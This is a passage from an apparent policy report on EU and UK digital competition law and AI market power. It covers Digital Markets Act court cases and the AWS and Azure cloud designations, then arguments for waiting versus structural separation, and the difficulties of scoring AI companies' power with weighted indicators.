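On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that it dismiss the appeal. The court had not ruled by early December. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that ByteDance wanted mere doubts to be enough to force an investigation. Biondi kept the General Court's higher standard, a "high degree of plausibility", and added that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also argued that the Commission must open an investigation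 when a company meets the standard. The General Court had said the opposite in June 2026, in a case about Meta, reading "may" in the law as giving the Commission a choice. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, a company with a good argument will be entitled to a full investigation. That would make the presumption fairer but add about five months to those cases.

Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, regards its rules of proof as the inverse of those under Article 102. Under Article 102, the authority has to prove its case, and the company can rebut it with ordinary evidence and bring new evidence to court. Under the DMA, the company has to prove the exception, to a high standard, with material it submitted at the start. Schrepel argues that this lets the EU get the same outcomes as under Article 102 while having to prove less. Defenders of the DMA could accept nearly all of this description, because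 reducing what the EU has to prove was the aim. But they have to show that the consequences are mild enough to justify the standard of proof. That standard seems right for a duty to let users delete a preinstalled app, but would be hard to defend for the forced sale of a cloud business.

### Meta, and the services that escaped

Meta did better than ByteDance. On 3 June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation of Meta's messaging service, Messenger, but annulled that of Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods. The judgment, reprinted in kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026), shows what happens when a regulator has to count something that nobody has counted before.

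Meta argued that Messenger was only Facebook's chat function and that businesses mostly reach customers by telephone and email. The court pointed out that Messenger has a separate app and far more than 10,000 business users. Meta also cited a figure that 73% of people who use messaging services use more than one, but it covered only Germany in 2021 and did not show how much time they spent on each. To rebut the presumption, a company therefore needs specific data for the whole EU rather than general claims about competition. Meta also objected that treating Messenger as a separate service would discourage companies from developing separate features. The judges replied that the effect on innovation is not among the criteria for designation.

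The Commission had no official count of Marketplace's business users, so it used a category from Meta's internal systems. "Power sellers" were people who had posted at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80% of them of the same kind. Marketplace had more than 100,000 power sellers in each year from 2020 to 2022. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in each category, and to 5 for vehicles, car parts and property. A power seller needed at least 23 listings of the same kind in a month, so nobody could qualify under the new limits.

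The Commission's decision called this limit a future plan, although Meta had reported that it was already in force. The Commission also thought it should look only at data from the previous three financial years. The court held that the three-year window applies to the user thresholds, but that whether Marketplace was the kind of service the law covers depended on the facts on the day of the decision. The Commission had not explained why a service with no business users, by the Commission's own measure, was still a place where businesses met consumers.

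The ruling reported in Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) had little practical effect. The Commission had already dropped Marketplace from the DMA's list in April 2025, after Meta removed more business sellers and their number fell below 10,000. That was the first time a service left the list, so the DMA has a working exit rule. Fewer businesses now depend on Meta, but some of the small traders the law protects lost a place to sell. An AI score that counted business customers would give companies the same reason to remove them, and a regulator that relied on a company's own categories would find it hard to object.

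Apple also tried to reduce its numbers by treating the versions of its App Store for different devices as separate services. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that the General Court rejected this on 8 July 2026 because all the versions connect app developers with users. Without that ruling, any company near a threshold could have divided its service by device and counted each part separately.

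Other companies persuaded the Commission without going to court. In 2023 it exempted Gmail, Outlook and Samsung's browser. In February 2024, after investigations, it exempted Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. It exempted Apple Ads and Apple Maps in February 2026, ten weeks after Apple's notification. That makes at least nine exemptions, compared with 23 services on the list at the end of 2025. This is a high number for a rule that allows rebuttal only "exceptionally", and it weakens the complaint that the presumption is a formality.

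Rivals can also challenge an exemption. The Norwegian browser company Opera argued that Edge is the gateway Windows users have to pass through to download any other browser, even if they never open Edge again. The General Court dismissed the case on 2 September 2026, according to *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the General Court's rulings on ByteDance, Meta, Apple and Opera, the Commission lost only on Marketplace.

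### Designation without the numbers: the cloud cases

The user thresholds suit services that people knowingly use, but they suit infrastructure poorly. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU, yet neither met the thresholds, probably because most people reach a cloud service through another company's product. A patient whose hospital keeps its records on Azure, for example, would not usually count as an Azure user.

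The European Union gave the Commission a slower route for companies that don't meet the thresholds. After a market investigation, the Commission can designate such a company if it meets the requirements of Article 3. The Commission looks at network effects, advantages from data, how hard it is for customers to switch, and whether the company owns several stages of the supply chain. It must also consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. The company has no presumption to rebut, because the Commission has to make the case.

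The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. It sent Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view on 25 June 2026 and designated both on 8 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The law sets targets of six months for a preliminary view and twelve for a decision. The Commission took just over seven months and just under thirteen, which is punctual by the standards of competition authorities. The companies have six months to comply, so the duties take effect in June 2027, nearly nineteen months after the investigations opened.

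Most of the delay came before the Commission opened these cases. It found that the two companies had led the market for nearly two decades, and it could have opened the cases in May 2023, when the DMA began to apply. Instead, it spent the first two and a half years on consumer platforms that had crossed the thresholds. Supporters of automatic tiers would expect this, because officials who have to start a process themselves put other work first, while crossing a threshold starts it automatically.

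The other reasons were that many businesses in travel, health care, finance and retail use AWS and Azure to reach consumers, and that the services' technical features make them hard to leave. The Commission added that large investments in AI services reinforce both, as businesses increasingly need AI to deliver their own services. It could probably have designated AWS and Azure without considering AI. Even so, Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three companies that Stead and Hobbs credit with two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, now have special duties in the EU because of the power of their cloud businesses. The third, Google, was not part of the investigations.

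It is less clear whether these duties suit cloud computing, since lawmakers wrote most of them with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind. In November 2025 the Commission opened a separate investigation into that question, covering obstacles to interoperability, customers' access to their data, bundling and unbalanced contracts. Its report is due by May 2027, a few weeks before AWS and Azure have to comply.

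The same slower route contains something like a lower tier. If a company is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be, the Commission can impose only the duties needed to stop it from entrenching itself by unfair means. This may be the most useful clause in the DMA for regulating a fast-growing AI company, provided the company offers a service the law covers.

### The steps after designation

Apart from that clause, the DMA has one tier of power. A service with 45 million users and a service with 400 million have nearly the same duties. Gatekeepers may not, for instance, combine a person's data across services without consent or rank their own products above rivals'. They must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, submit an audited description of how they profile consumers, and inform the Commission of planned acquisitions in the digital sector.

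From there the response escalates with misconduct, starting with talks, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In April 2025 the Commission closed a case about browser choice on the iPhone without a fine, because Apple had improved the screen on which users pick a browser and had made its own apps removable. If details remain unsettled after these talks, the Commission can issue a specification decision, a binding technical instruction that carries no penalty. Its first two, issued in March 2025 after a six-month process, set out how Apple must let other makers' watches and headphones work with the iPhone and how it must handle developers' requests for access. In July 2026 it gave Google two more sets of instructions, on rival AI services' access to Android and on sharing search data, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability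 on Android* (2026) announced.

The next step is a non-compliance decision, which usually carries a fine. The fine can be up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or up to 20% if the company repeats the same or a similar breach in the same service within eight years. A company that still does not comply risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day.

The Commission's decision of 23 July 2026 on Google Search shows how this step works and concerns the same practice as the 2010 case. Google puts its own shopping, hotel, flight and sports results at the top of the page or gives them pictures and filters, while similar services from other companies appear as ordinary links. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* counted nine favoured services in the 153-page decision, including a solitaire game. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193*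 (2026) sets out the chronology. Google had to comply from 7 March 2024. The Commission opened proceedings on 25 March and sent four requests for information over the next five months. In March 2025 Google reported that it had changed nothing since the previous year. The Commission sent its preliminary findings two weeks later and issued its final decision sixteen months after that.

The case lasted 28 months from opening to decision. The shopping case took 79 months to reach the same point, so the DMA was nearly three times as fast, and it covered many more services. But 28 months is more than twice the Commission's twelve-month target, even though the Commission did not have to define a market or prove harm to competition. Presuming power from size clearly speeds up designation, but it does much less to speed up a dispute over whether a company has obeyed.

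According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission fined Google €460 million for its search results and, in a second decision on the same day, €430 million for restricting how developers on its app store could direct customers to offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to comply. It was the third company penalized under the Act, after Apple (€500 million) and Meta (€200 million) in 2025, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Together, the two fines were about 0.3% of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024, while the cap for each decision was 10%. The Commission had reasons for restraint, since Google was already testing changes that it called substantial progress. It also left for further talks how the search decision applies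 to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer queries with generated text and may soon matter more than the order of the links.

Article 18 contains the top step. If the Commission has issued at least three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, the law treats the non-compliance as systematic. The Commission can then investigate for twelve months, or up to eighteen with extensions. If it finds that the company has also maintained, strengthened or extended its position, the Commission can impose any behavioural or structural remedy that is proportionate and necessary, including a temporary ban on acquisitions. Google received two of the three decisions on the same day. The third could come from an investigation that the Commission opened in November 2025 into how Google demotes parts of news sites that carry material from commercial partners.

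The DMA allows structural remedies only after repeated breaches, so a gatekeeper that obeyed every duty could keep growing without ever facing one. That is reasonable for a law about fair treatment of businesses and consumers, but as a model for graduated responses to AI power, it omits companies that gain a dangerous degree of control lawfully. For example, the DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions but does not let it block them unless the company's repeated breaches have already triggered Article 18. Gatekeepers reported 36 planned deals in 2025, many of them in AI, and several consisted mainly of hiring another company's key staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

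### Why generative AI is not on the list

The DMA applies only to ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediation (which includes marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Generative AI is not among them. The EU adopted the law on 14 September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

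An AI product can still fall under the DMA if it fits one of the ten descriptions. AI Overviews count as part of Google Search. A chatbot that books a table or controls a thermostat closely resembles a virtual assistant, which the law defines as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot could instead count as a search engine. The Commission classified ChatGPT as one in August 2026 under the separate Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A laboratory that mainly sells other companies access to its models is harder to place, unless the Commission can treat that service as cloud computing.

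The Commission cannot add a service to the list by itself. Under Article 19 it can investigate for up to 18 months and then propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the member states have to pass. The original law took 21 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, adding generative AI would take more than three years.

The duties would start late even for a chatbot that fitted the list from its first day. Suppose a company launched one in November 2022 and it passed the user thresholds in 2023. It could not meet them for three financial years in a row until the end of 2025. With two months to notify, nine weeks for the decision and six months to comply, its duties would begin in November 2026, four years after launch and nearly two years later than on the banks' timetable. The Commission could use the slower route to act before the three years were up, but then it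 would lose the presumption. The three-year test protects companies whose success may not last, but a version for AI would probably need a shorter period.

### Duties made to measure in Britain

The United Kingdom, by contrast, requires a minimum size but does not presume power from it. Under its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a company can have "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must also investigate, normally for up to nine months, and find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The status lasts five years.

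The CMA then writes conduct requirements for that company, whereas the DMA applies a standard list. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google this status in general search, and later that month it gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms. The search designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. Because the British law isn't limited to a fixed list of services, the CMA could regulate a chatbot or a model supplier without new legislation.

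This flexibility would suit AI, where one company's power may come from chips, another's from cloud contracts and another's from a popular assistant. A single list of duties would fit none of them well. But flexibility also leaves more decisions to officials, which gives ministers and companies more to influence. In January 2025, when the British regime took effect, the government pushed out the CMA's chair because it wanted more emphasis on economic growth, and the interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business.

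## The case against a ladder: prove harm first, or separate firms at once

The bank surcharge and the DMA both let a public authority act because of a company's size, before anyone shows that it has done harm. Some critics would wait for proof of unlawful conduct in a particular market. Others would separate a dominant company's businesses by rule from the start, because they think each step of a graduated response gives the company more time to entrench itself.

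### The cost of restraining the wrong company

The argument for waiting owes most to Frank Easterbrook, an American legal scholar who later became a federal judge. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) starts from how little judges know about business practices. Companies try dozens of practices and drop most of them, and even they often can't explain why the rest work. Every successful practice takes business from somebody, who may sue. A judge who sees a failing competitor and a defendant that can't explain its own success well may well ban the practice as a precaution.

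Easterbrook's central claim is that courts do more harm by banning a useful practice than by tolerating a harmful monopoly. A monopoly's high prices eventually attract rivals, which reduces the damage, but precedent extends a mistaken ban to every other company. Companies that are sued then tend to deny using the practice instead of defending it, so judges rarely hear the evidence that might change their minds. Easterbrook concedes that rivals may take a long time to arrive.

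The argument has a simple arithmetical form. Let F be the total cost of restraining a company that would have done no harm, and W the total cost of waiting when the company is harmful. Intervention is worthwhile if the probability that the company is harmful exceeds

F ÷ (F + W)

Suppose a mistaken ban costs $10 billion a year for 20 years, or $200 billion in total. Wrongly tolerating a monopoly also costs $10 billion in the first year, but that harm halves every year, so it adds up to about $20 billion. A regulator should then impose a ban only if it is at least 91% sure that the ban is not a mistake.

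A regulator could easily make the first mistake in AI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. The deal gave OpenAI the machines it needed to challenge Google, but it could also have looked like a cloud giant shutting its competitors out of a promising laboratory. If a regulator had blocked the deal for that reason, nobody would have known what had been lost.

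In *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* (2015), Jonathan Baker, an economist and law professor, rejects the usual estimates of these costs. He argues that opponents of antitrust enforcement systematically overstate how often courts condemn harmless conduct and understate how often they excuse harmful conduct. American courts had also become much friendlier to defendants since the 1970s, so Easterbrook's worry about hostile judges was less justified than before.

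Defenders of a ladder can accept the formula and change the numbers. If an exit rule ends a mistaken access duty after two years instead of 20, F falls to $20 billion and the regulator needs to be only 50% sure. If the company can also entrench itself, so that the harm doesn't fade, W rises to $200 billion and the required certainty drops to 9%. A forced sale would still require far stronger evidence, which is why a ladder reserves it for the top tier.

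### The "taxonomy trap"

In June 2026 CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, published a study it had commissioned from Thibault Schrepel, the critic of the DMA's rules of proof. The study applies the case for waiting to AI. The association's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, all gatekeepers that would face new duties if the EU added generative AI to the DMA. The association took a different view of dominance in 2003, when Microsoft's rivals were prominent members. In a report published during the American antitrust proceedings against Microsoft, it called a single dominant operating system "inherently dangerous", according to *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019).

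The members' interest is a reason to check the argument, which may still be right. According to Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'*, Schrepel regards AI as a general-purpose technology that doesn't fit a list of services. He identifies three mismatches:

- The DMA assumes that data stays within one service, but AI developers use data across training, later adjustment, everyday operation and the system's memory.
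- The DMA assumes stable points of access, but AI agents choose their connections while they work.
- The ban on self-preferencing concerns the ranking of existing items, but generative systems produce new content.

Schrepel thinks a separate category for generative AI would soon be out of date. Extending the present rules would also treat competitors unequally, because a company with great power in AI but no designated service would have no duties. He concludes that case-by-case enforcement, including under Article 102, is the only workable approach.

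The point about unequal treatment is a strong objection to the DMA's list, but it also supports measuring a company's power directly, as a ladder would. The mismatch over access seems less serious than Schrepel suggests. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) judges the Commission's draft instructions to Google on Android to be well targeted. The draft covers how users call up an assistant, what it can see and do on the phone, and which built-in models it can use. The mismatch over self-preferencing is harder to dismiss, since the Commission has yet to settle how its search decision applies to generated answers.

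Case-by-case enforcement can also be slow. The Google Shopping case took more than six years to reach a fine, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which defends competition law as more adaptable than rules for a single sector, grants that it may work slowly. Such a delay is tolerable if the market corrects itself in the meantime, as CCIA Europe says AI markets do. It had already described European generative AI as "dynamic and contestable" at every level of the supply chain (CCIA Europe, 2025).

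### Do the leaders change quickly?

Leads among AI models do erode. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the research group Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, and no later model has led for a third as long. From February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*. In the account given in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable until Google overtook it in autumn 2025.

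The gaps between leading models are also small. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were within 25 Elo points of each other on a leaderboard where people compare answers, according to UNU (United Nations University), citing Stanford's AI Index. On the standard Elo scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons. Sitaraman, one of the main advocates of separation, writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek, then a small Chinese company, caught the American giants "flat footed" with a model that matched or beat theirs at a fraction of the cost.

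However, the figure of 17 counts models, so a company that beats its own record adds to it. For example, the first five models on Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) are two from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind and two more from OpenAI. The top model changed four times, but the top company changed only twice.

Ownership of computing capacity became more concentrated even as the best model changed every few weeks. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs credit more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. That is probably too high, because it would leave almost nothing of the 71% for Meta and Oracle. Epoch's shares are also approximate, because its data misses some owners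 and compares chips by their peak speed.

The two trends are compatible because the laboratories competing for the lead mostly rent their machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five companies for computing capacity. It estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. A new laboratory could therefore find machines, but it would probably have to rent them from companies that also build or finance rival models. The leading laboratories' share is also growing, which would leave less for newcomers.

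Fast turnover among models therefore supports waiting before restraining a company merely because it has the best one. It does little to support waiting to act on computing capacity, and the turnover itself may not last. ICLE points out that start-ups took the early lead in generative AI, as they had in the web industry of the 2000s. But Google and Facebook were once such start-ups, and *Regulating competition in generative AI* notes that the 2000s ended with dominant companies in search and app distribution. Goehsl (2026), in *What if disruption really happens*, expects that a successful newcomer and the old leader may both stay strong in their own parts of the market, and would apply the DMA's lighter duties for emerging gatekeepers to the newcomer.

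### Separation from the start

Lina Khan wrote *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* two years before she became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. The paper examines companies that run a platform and also sell on it, as Amazon does. Such a company competes with the sellers who are its customers. It can rank their products below its own, and it can see which ones sell well and copy them.

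Regulators usually respond to conflicts of interest with conduct rules, but these require a company to act against its own interests and a regulator to notice when it doesn't. In 2011 the US Justice Department let Google buy ITA, whose software ran flight searches for rival travel sites, on condition that Google keep those rivals' information behind an internal firewall. The public never learned whether the firewall worked, and Google closed outside access to the software a year after the condition expired. Separation would have removed the motive for misusing the information. AI has similar conflicts, such as Google renting computing capacity to Anthropic while its own Gemini models compete with Anthropic's.

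Khan also draws on a tradition in political philosophy in which domination is wrong even if the dominant party never interferes with anyone. This view is the deepest point of disagreement with people who want proof of harm. If a cloud company could cut off a laboratory at will, the laboratory may avoid offending it, and there may never be an unlawful act for a court to find.

The best-known political version of the idea came from Senator Elizabeth Warren's presidential campaign. *Here's How We Can Break Up Big Tech* (Warren, 2019) proposed designating a company as a "platform utility" if it had at least $25 billion in annual global revenue and offered the public a marketplace, an exchange or a platform connecting third parties. The company could not own both the platform and any business that used it. Amazon would have had to split its own-brand products from its marketplace, and Google would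 have had to spin off its search engine. Regulators, state attorneys general and injured companies could all have sued, and a company that broke the rules would have had to pay 5% of its annual revenue, or at least $1.25 billion for a company above the revenue threshold. The plan would fit AI poorly, since Nvidia has far more than $25 billion in revenue but doesn't run a marketplace.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adapts the idea to AI. It divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that this structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly. Its main proposal is to separate cloud computing from the layers above it, so Google could not own both its cloud business and Gemini. The Hepburn Act of 1906 did something similar when it barred American railroads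 from carrying most goods in which they had a stake.

They also explain why waiting for proof could fail in the United States. A cloud company could charge rival laboratories high prices while selling its own model cheaply. AT&T's rivals complained of a similar tactic in internet service, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2009 because AT&T had no duty to sell to them. A laboratory might also not sue a cloud company whose machines it rents. Meanwhile, the industry gains political influence, so it becomes harder to regulate just as its effects become clearer, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

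Political pressure may weaken step-by-step enforcement. Küsters, in *The Digital Markets Act under US Pressure*, found that overall activity under the DMA rose by 18% after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, while formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. The timing doesn't prove that pressure caused the fall, and the Commission fined Google twice in July 2026, after the study's April review. But a five-tier ladder gives a company several decisions to lobby against, whereas a separation law concentrates the lobbying in the legislature.

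### Can a ladder move fast enough?

A ladder doesn't have to start every company on the bottom step. A high score could put a company straight into a higher tier, and a regulator could freeze acquisitions while it decides what to do next. Defenders of a ladder can also point out that the leading proposals for separation contain steps and judgments too. Warren would have imposed only fair-dealing duties on platform companies with revenue between $90 million and $25 billion, which makes her plan a ladder with two tiers. Khan wants an analysis of each market and a review of any separation every two to three years, and she thinks market share may be a better test than revenue. Narechania and Sitaraman would not yet separate chips from cloud computing, because combining them may have real benefits.

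Separation may also solve less than its supporters hope. Khan acknowledges that separating a platform from the businesses on it doesn't remove the danger of many services failing together, because that danger comes from concentration. If Google sold its cloud business, the buyer would own the same machines. Separation can also raise prices, because two companies may each add a profit margin where one company added only one. Khan expects more innovation by outsiders to make up for such losses, but she accepts that whether it does will vary by industry.

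The case for a ladder is weak on speed. Google had to obey the DMA from March 2024, and the Commission could not realistically order a separation under the Act's rules on repeated breaches before the end of 2027. If a ladder for AI also took nearly four years to reach its top tier, those who want separation from the start would have been right to worry.

### The facts in dispute

The four views rest partly on values, such as whether power is objectionable before anyone abuses it. But much of the disagreement turns on questions that evidence could answer:

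- How accurately and how early can a regulator measure AI power? Automatic tiers need a more accurate score than a rebuttable presumption does.
- Does a lead in computing capacity last, and does it carry over into models and applications? The case for waiting is much stronger if it doesn't.
- Do disclosure, review and access duties change what a dominant company can do to others? If they have little effect, a ladder mostly postpones separation.
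- How much power does separation remove, at what cost, and how hard is it to reverse?
- Will officials use severe powers against a company their government depends on, and will courts let those powers take effect automatically? An automatic tier helps with reluctant officials only if the answer to the second part is yes.

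## Can AI power be scored well enough to trigger action?

Triggering interventions automatically requires a score, and nobody has yet built one for AI power. The most developed plan is *The AI Power Disparity Index*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the Australian National University and the institute Data & Society published in 2025. It explains what an index should measure and how experts might agree on the details. But it has no agreed indicators, weights or data, so nobody can yet use it to compare Google's power with OpenAI's.

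### Power over whom?

The plan starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 described power as a relation between two actors. A has power over B if A can change what B does. The researchers take four dimensions of power from Dahl. For a cloud company that rents machines to an AI laboratory, they might look like this:

- The bases are the company's resources, such as data centers and cash, which have no effect until it uses them.
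- The means are the ways it can use them, such as threatening to end the rental contract.
- The scope is the part of the laboratory's behaviour that the company can affect, perhaps its choice of partners but not its hiring.
- The degree is how far the company can change the probability of a particular action. If its threat raises the chance that the laboratory drops a lawsuit from 20% to 70%, the degree is 50 percentage points.

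The researchers would also record what each side loses by making a threat or complying with one, and how many others are in the laboratory's position.

The index would cover at least four groups: the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society. It would measure power in both directions between each pair, so it would capture both a government gaining power over its citizens through AI and a company gaining power over the government. That is an advantage over the bank score, which covers only banks. But a ladder needs a score for each company, and "the technology sector" includes both Microsoft and a start-up with five employees. The researchers suggest that a finished index could split the sector into its main companies.

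A harder problem is that the researchers consider it futile to measure an actor's total power with one absolute number. A company's hold over universities, which need its money and machines, differs from its hold over a ministry. The researchers would instead publish a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair of actors and a written report on the nuances. They allow for adding the figures up but warn that the dimensions may not be comparable. This approach is sensible for an index that informs public debate, but an automatic tier requires reducing all of this information to a yes-or-no decision about whether to intervene.

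### Ten steps, of which one is complete

The standard guide to building an index of this kind is a 2008 handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers follow it and have concentrated on the first of its ten recommended steps.

| Step | What it would involve for AI power |
|---|---|
| 1. Theoretical framework | Define power and decide whose power counts |
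| 2. Data selection | Choose indicators that outsiders can check |
| 3. Missing data | Estimate what companies don't report |
| 4. Multivariate analysis | Find indicators that measure the same thing twice |
| 5. Normalisation | Put chips, users and dollars on a common scale |
| 6. Weighting and aggregation | Decide how much each indicator counts, and whether strength in one offsets weakness in another |
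| 7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and see which results change |
| 8. Return to the data | Work out which indicators drive each company's score |
| 9. Links to other indicators | Compare the scores with other evidence, such as prices or failed attempts to switch supplier |
| 10. Visualisation | Present the results so that readers don't misread them |

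Sensitivity analysis is probably the most important of these for a ladder. A regulator that orders a company to share its machines may have to defend its method in court, whereas a magazine can print a ranking that would change under another method.

The researchers recommend choosing the indicators with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everybody's answers and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity should stop prominent participants from dominating. The experts would include people from technology companies, who know the industry best. Including them is reasonable for a research index, but if a company could lose its cloud business because of a high score, its employees would have a strong reason to argue for indicators on which it scores low.

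### What outsiders can see

Four indicators come up most often in discussions of AI power. Outsiders can see part of each one.

| Indicator | Public information | What mainly the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Chip sales, building permits, power connections, outside estimates | How many chips are running, who rents them and for what |
| Users | Company announcements, and the EU user counts that platforms and search engines have to publish every six months | How many accounts belong to the same person, how heavily people use the product, how many reach the model through another company's product |
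| Revenue | Audited totals from listed companies, selected figures from private ones | How much of a bundle's price is for AI |
| Dependence of governments and businesses | Many public contracts, some disclosures about very large customers | The full list of customers, including those who buy through resellers, and how deeply each has built the product into its work |

Computing capacity is the easiest measure of AI power to verify, because data centers are large and use a great deal of electricity. But the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's share is still 50% higher than the bottom. A regulator would also need a rule for counting rented machines. If a cloud company owns the machines and a laboratory has exclusive use of them for five years, both have some power over how they are used, but counting them twice would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

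User counts depend on definitions. One company may report weekly users and another monthly users, and a person who opens a chatbot once a month counts the same as a programmer who relies on it all day. Revenue can also mislead because it can rise without any new outside customer, as when a cloud company invests in a laboratory that spends the money on that company's machines.

Dependence is the closest of the four to power in Dahl's sense, and it has the worst data. Suppose two ministries each pay the same company $10 million a year. One uses a chatbot to draft letters and could change supplier within a week, while the other has built its benefits system around the company's model and might need years. The contracts would look alike from outside, and even the second ministry may not know how long a move would take until it tries.

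So the indicators with the best data mostly measure the bases of power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* cites a list of common mistakes in measuring power, including treating resources as power and reducing power to one number. A score based on computing capacity, users and revenue would make both mistakes. It could still help show where to look, but it wouldn't show that the company had changed anybody's behaviour.

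### Weights can decide which company crosses the threshold

Suppose a regulator had perfect data on two indicators and set the threshold at a score of 30. Firm A owns many machines but has few users, and the reverse is true of Firm B.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing capacity | 45% | 15% |
| Share of users | 10% | 50% |
| Score with equal weights | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Score with 70% of the weight on computing capacity and 30% on users | 34.5 | 25.5 |

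With equal weights, only Firm B crosses the threshold. With 70/30 weights, only Firm A does, although neither company has changed at all. If *w* is the weight on computing capacity, the scores are:

Firm A = 10 + 35*w*

Firm B = 50 − 35*w*

Both firms score 30 when *w* is four-sevenths, or about 57%. At any higher weight only Firm A is above the threshold, and at any lower weight only Firm B is. Two experts who favoured weights of 55% and 60% would therefore regulate different companies, though they would hardly think they disagreed.

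Scores based on equal weights depend on which indicators are in the list, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice. Suppose the regulator adds cloud revenue, of which Firm A has 45% and Firm B 15%. With three equal weights, Firm A scores 33.3 and Firm B 26.7, so the threshold now applies to Firm A. Cloud revenue mostly reflects computing capacity, so adding it in effect counts that capacity twice. The handbook's fourth step is meant to find such overlaps.

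The method of combining the indicators matters as much as the weights. If each company's score were its higher share, both would cross the threshold, with 45 and 50. If a company had to exceed 30% on both indicators, neither would qualify. The bank rules and the DMA differ in a similar way, since an American bank must meet the higher of two surcharges, while a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper only if it meets every condition. Dependence on machines and dependence on a consumer product are separate dangers, so an averaged score seems the wrong default for AI. With equal weights, a company that controlled nearly all computing capacity but had no consumer product would score about 50, the same as a company with half of each.

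Even experienced regulators can fail to give each part of a score the weight they intend. The Federal Reserve meant short-term wholesale funding to make up 20% of scores under the second American method, but it had little data when it set the conversion factor in 2015. The actual share was 30.7% at the end of 2016 and 28.9% at the end of 2024. Better Markets (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, suggests that the excess may reflect real growth in risky funding. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, since the share was already too high in 2016 and has fallen slightly since.

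### How banks behave near a threshold

Once a score has consequences, the companies it measures have a reason to change it. Bank surcharges provide about a decade of evidence on how companies respond.

Migueis and Peirce tested whether banks slow their growth as they near a higher band. They used the Basel figures for 2013 to 2021 and left out years that a bank began with a score below 100, because no such bank passed 130 in the following year. That left 276 bank-years from 40 banks. For each of 12 indicators, they compared growth at banks whose last score was within about 5% of a higher band with growth at the others. In the lowest band, for example, a bank counted as close if it scored from about 219 to 229. They controlled for differences between years and, in one version of the test, for lasting differences between banks.

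The results were weak. After adjusting for differences between banks, those near a higher band increased their trading and available-for-sale securities 18.7 percentage points less than the rest. Without that adjustment, the gap was 5.2 points and could easily have been chance. For claims on other financial firms, the gap was clear without the adjustment, at 7.7 points, but uncertain with it, at 4.1 points. No indicator showed a statistically significant slowdown in both versions. The two versions produced 24 estimates for banks near a higher band, of which three were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce two or three.

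Total scores followed the same pattern, growing 0.9 percentage points less near a higher band, a difference well within the margin of error. A smaller test with 40 observations of the eight American G-SIBs even found that one indicator, securities outstanding, grew faster near a threshold. The sample's total exposures rose by 48.5% between 2013 and 2021, which Migueis and Peirce take as a sign that the surcharge did little to limit growth.

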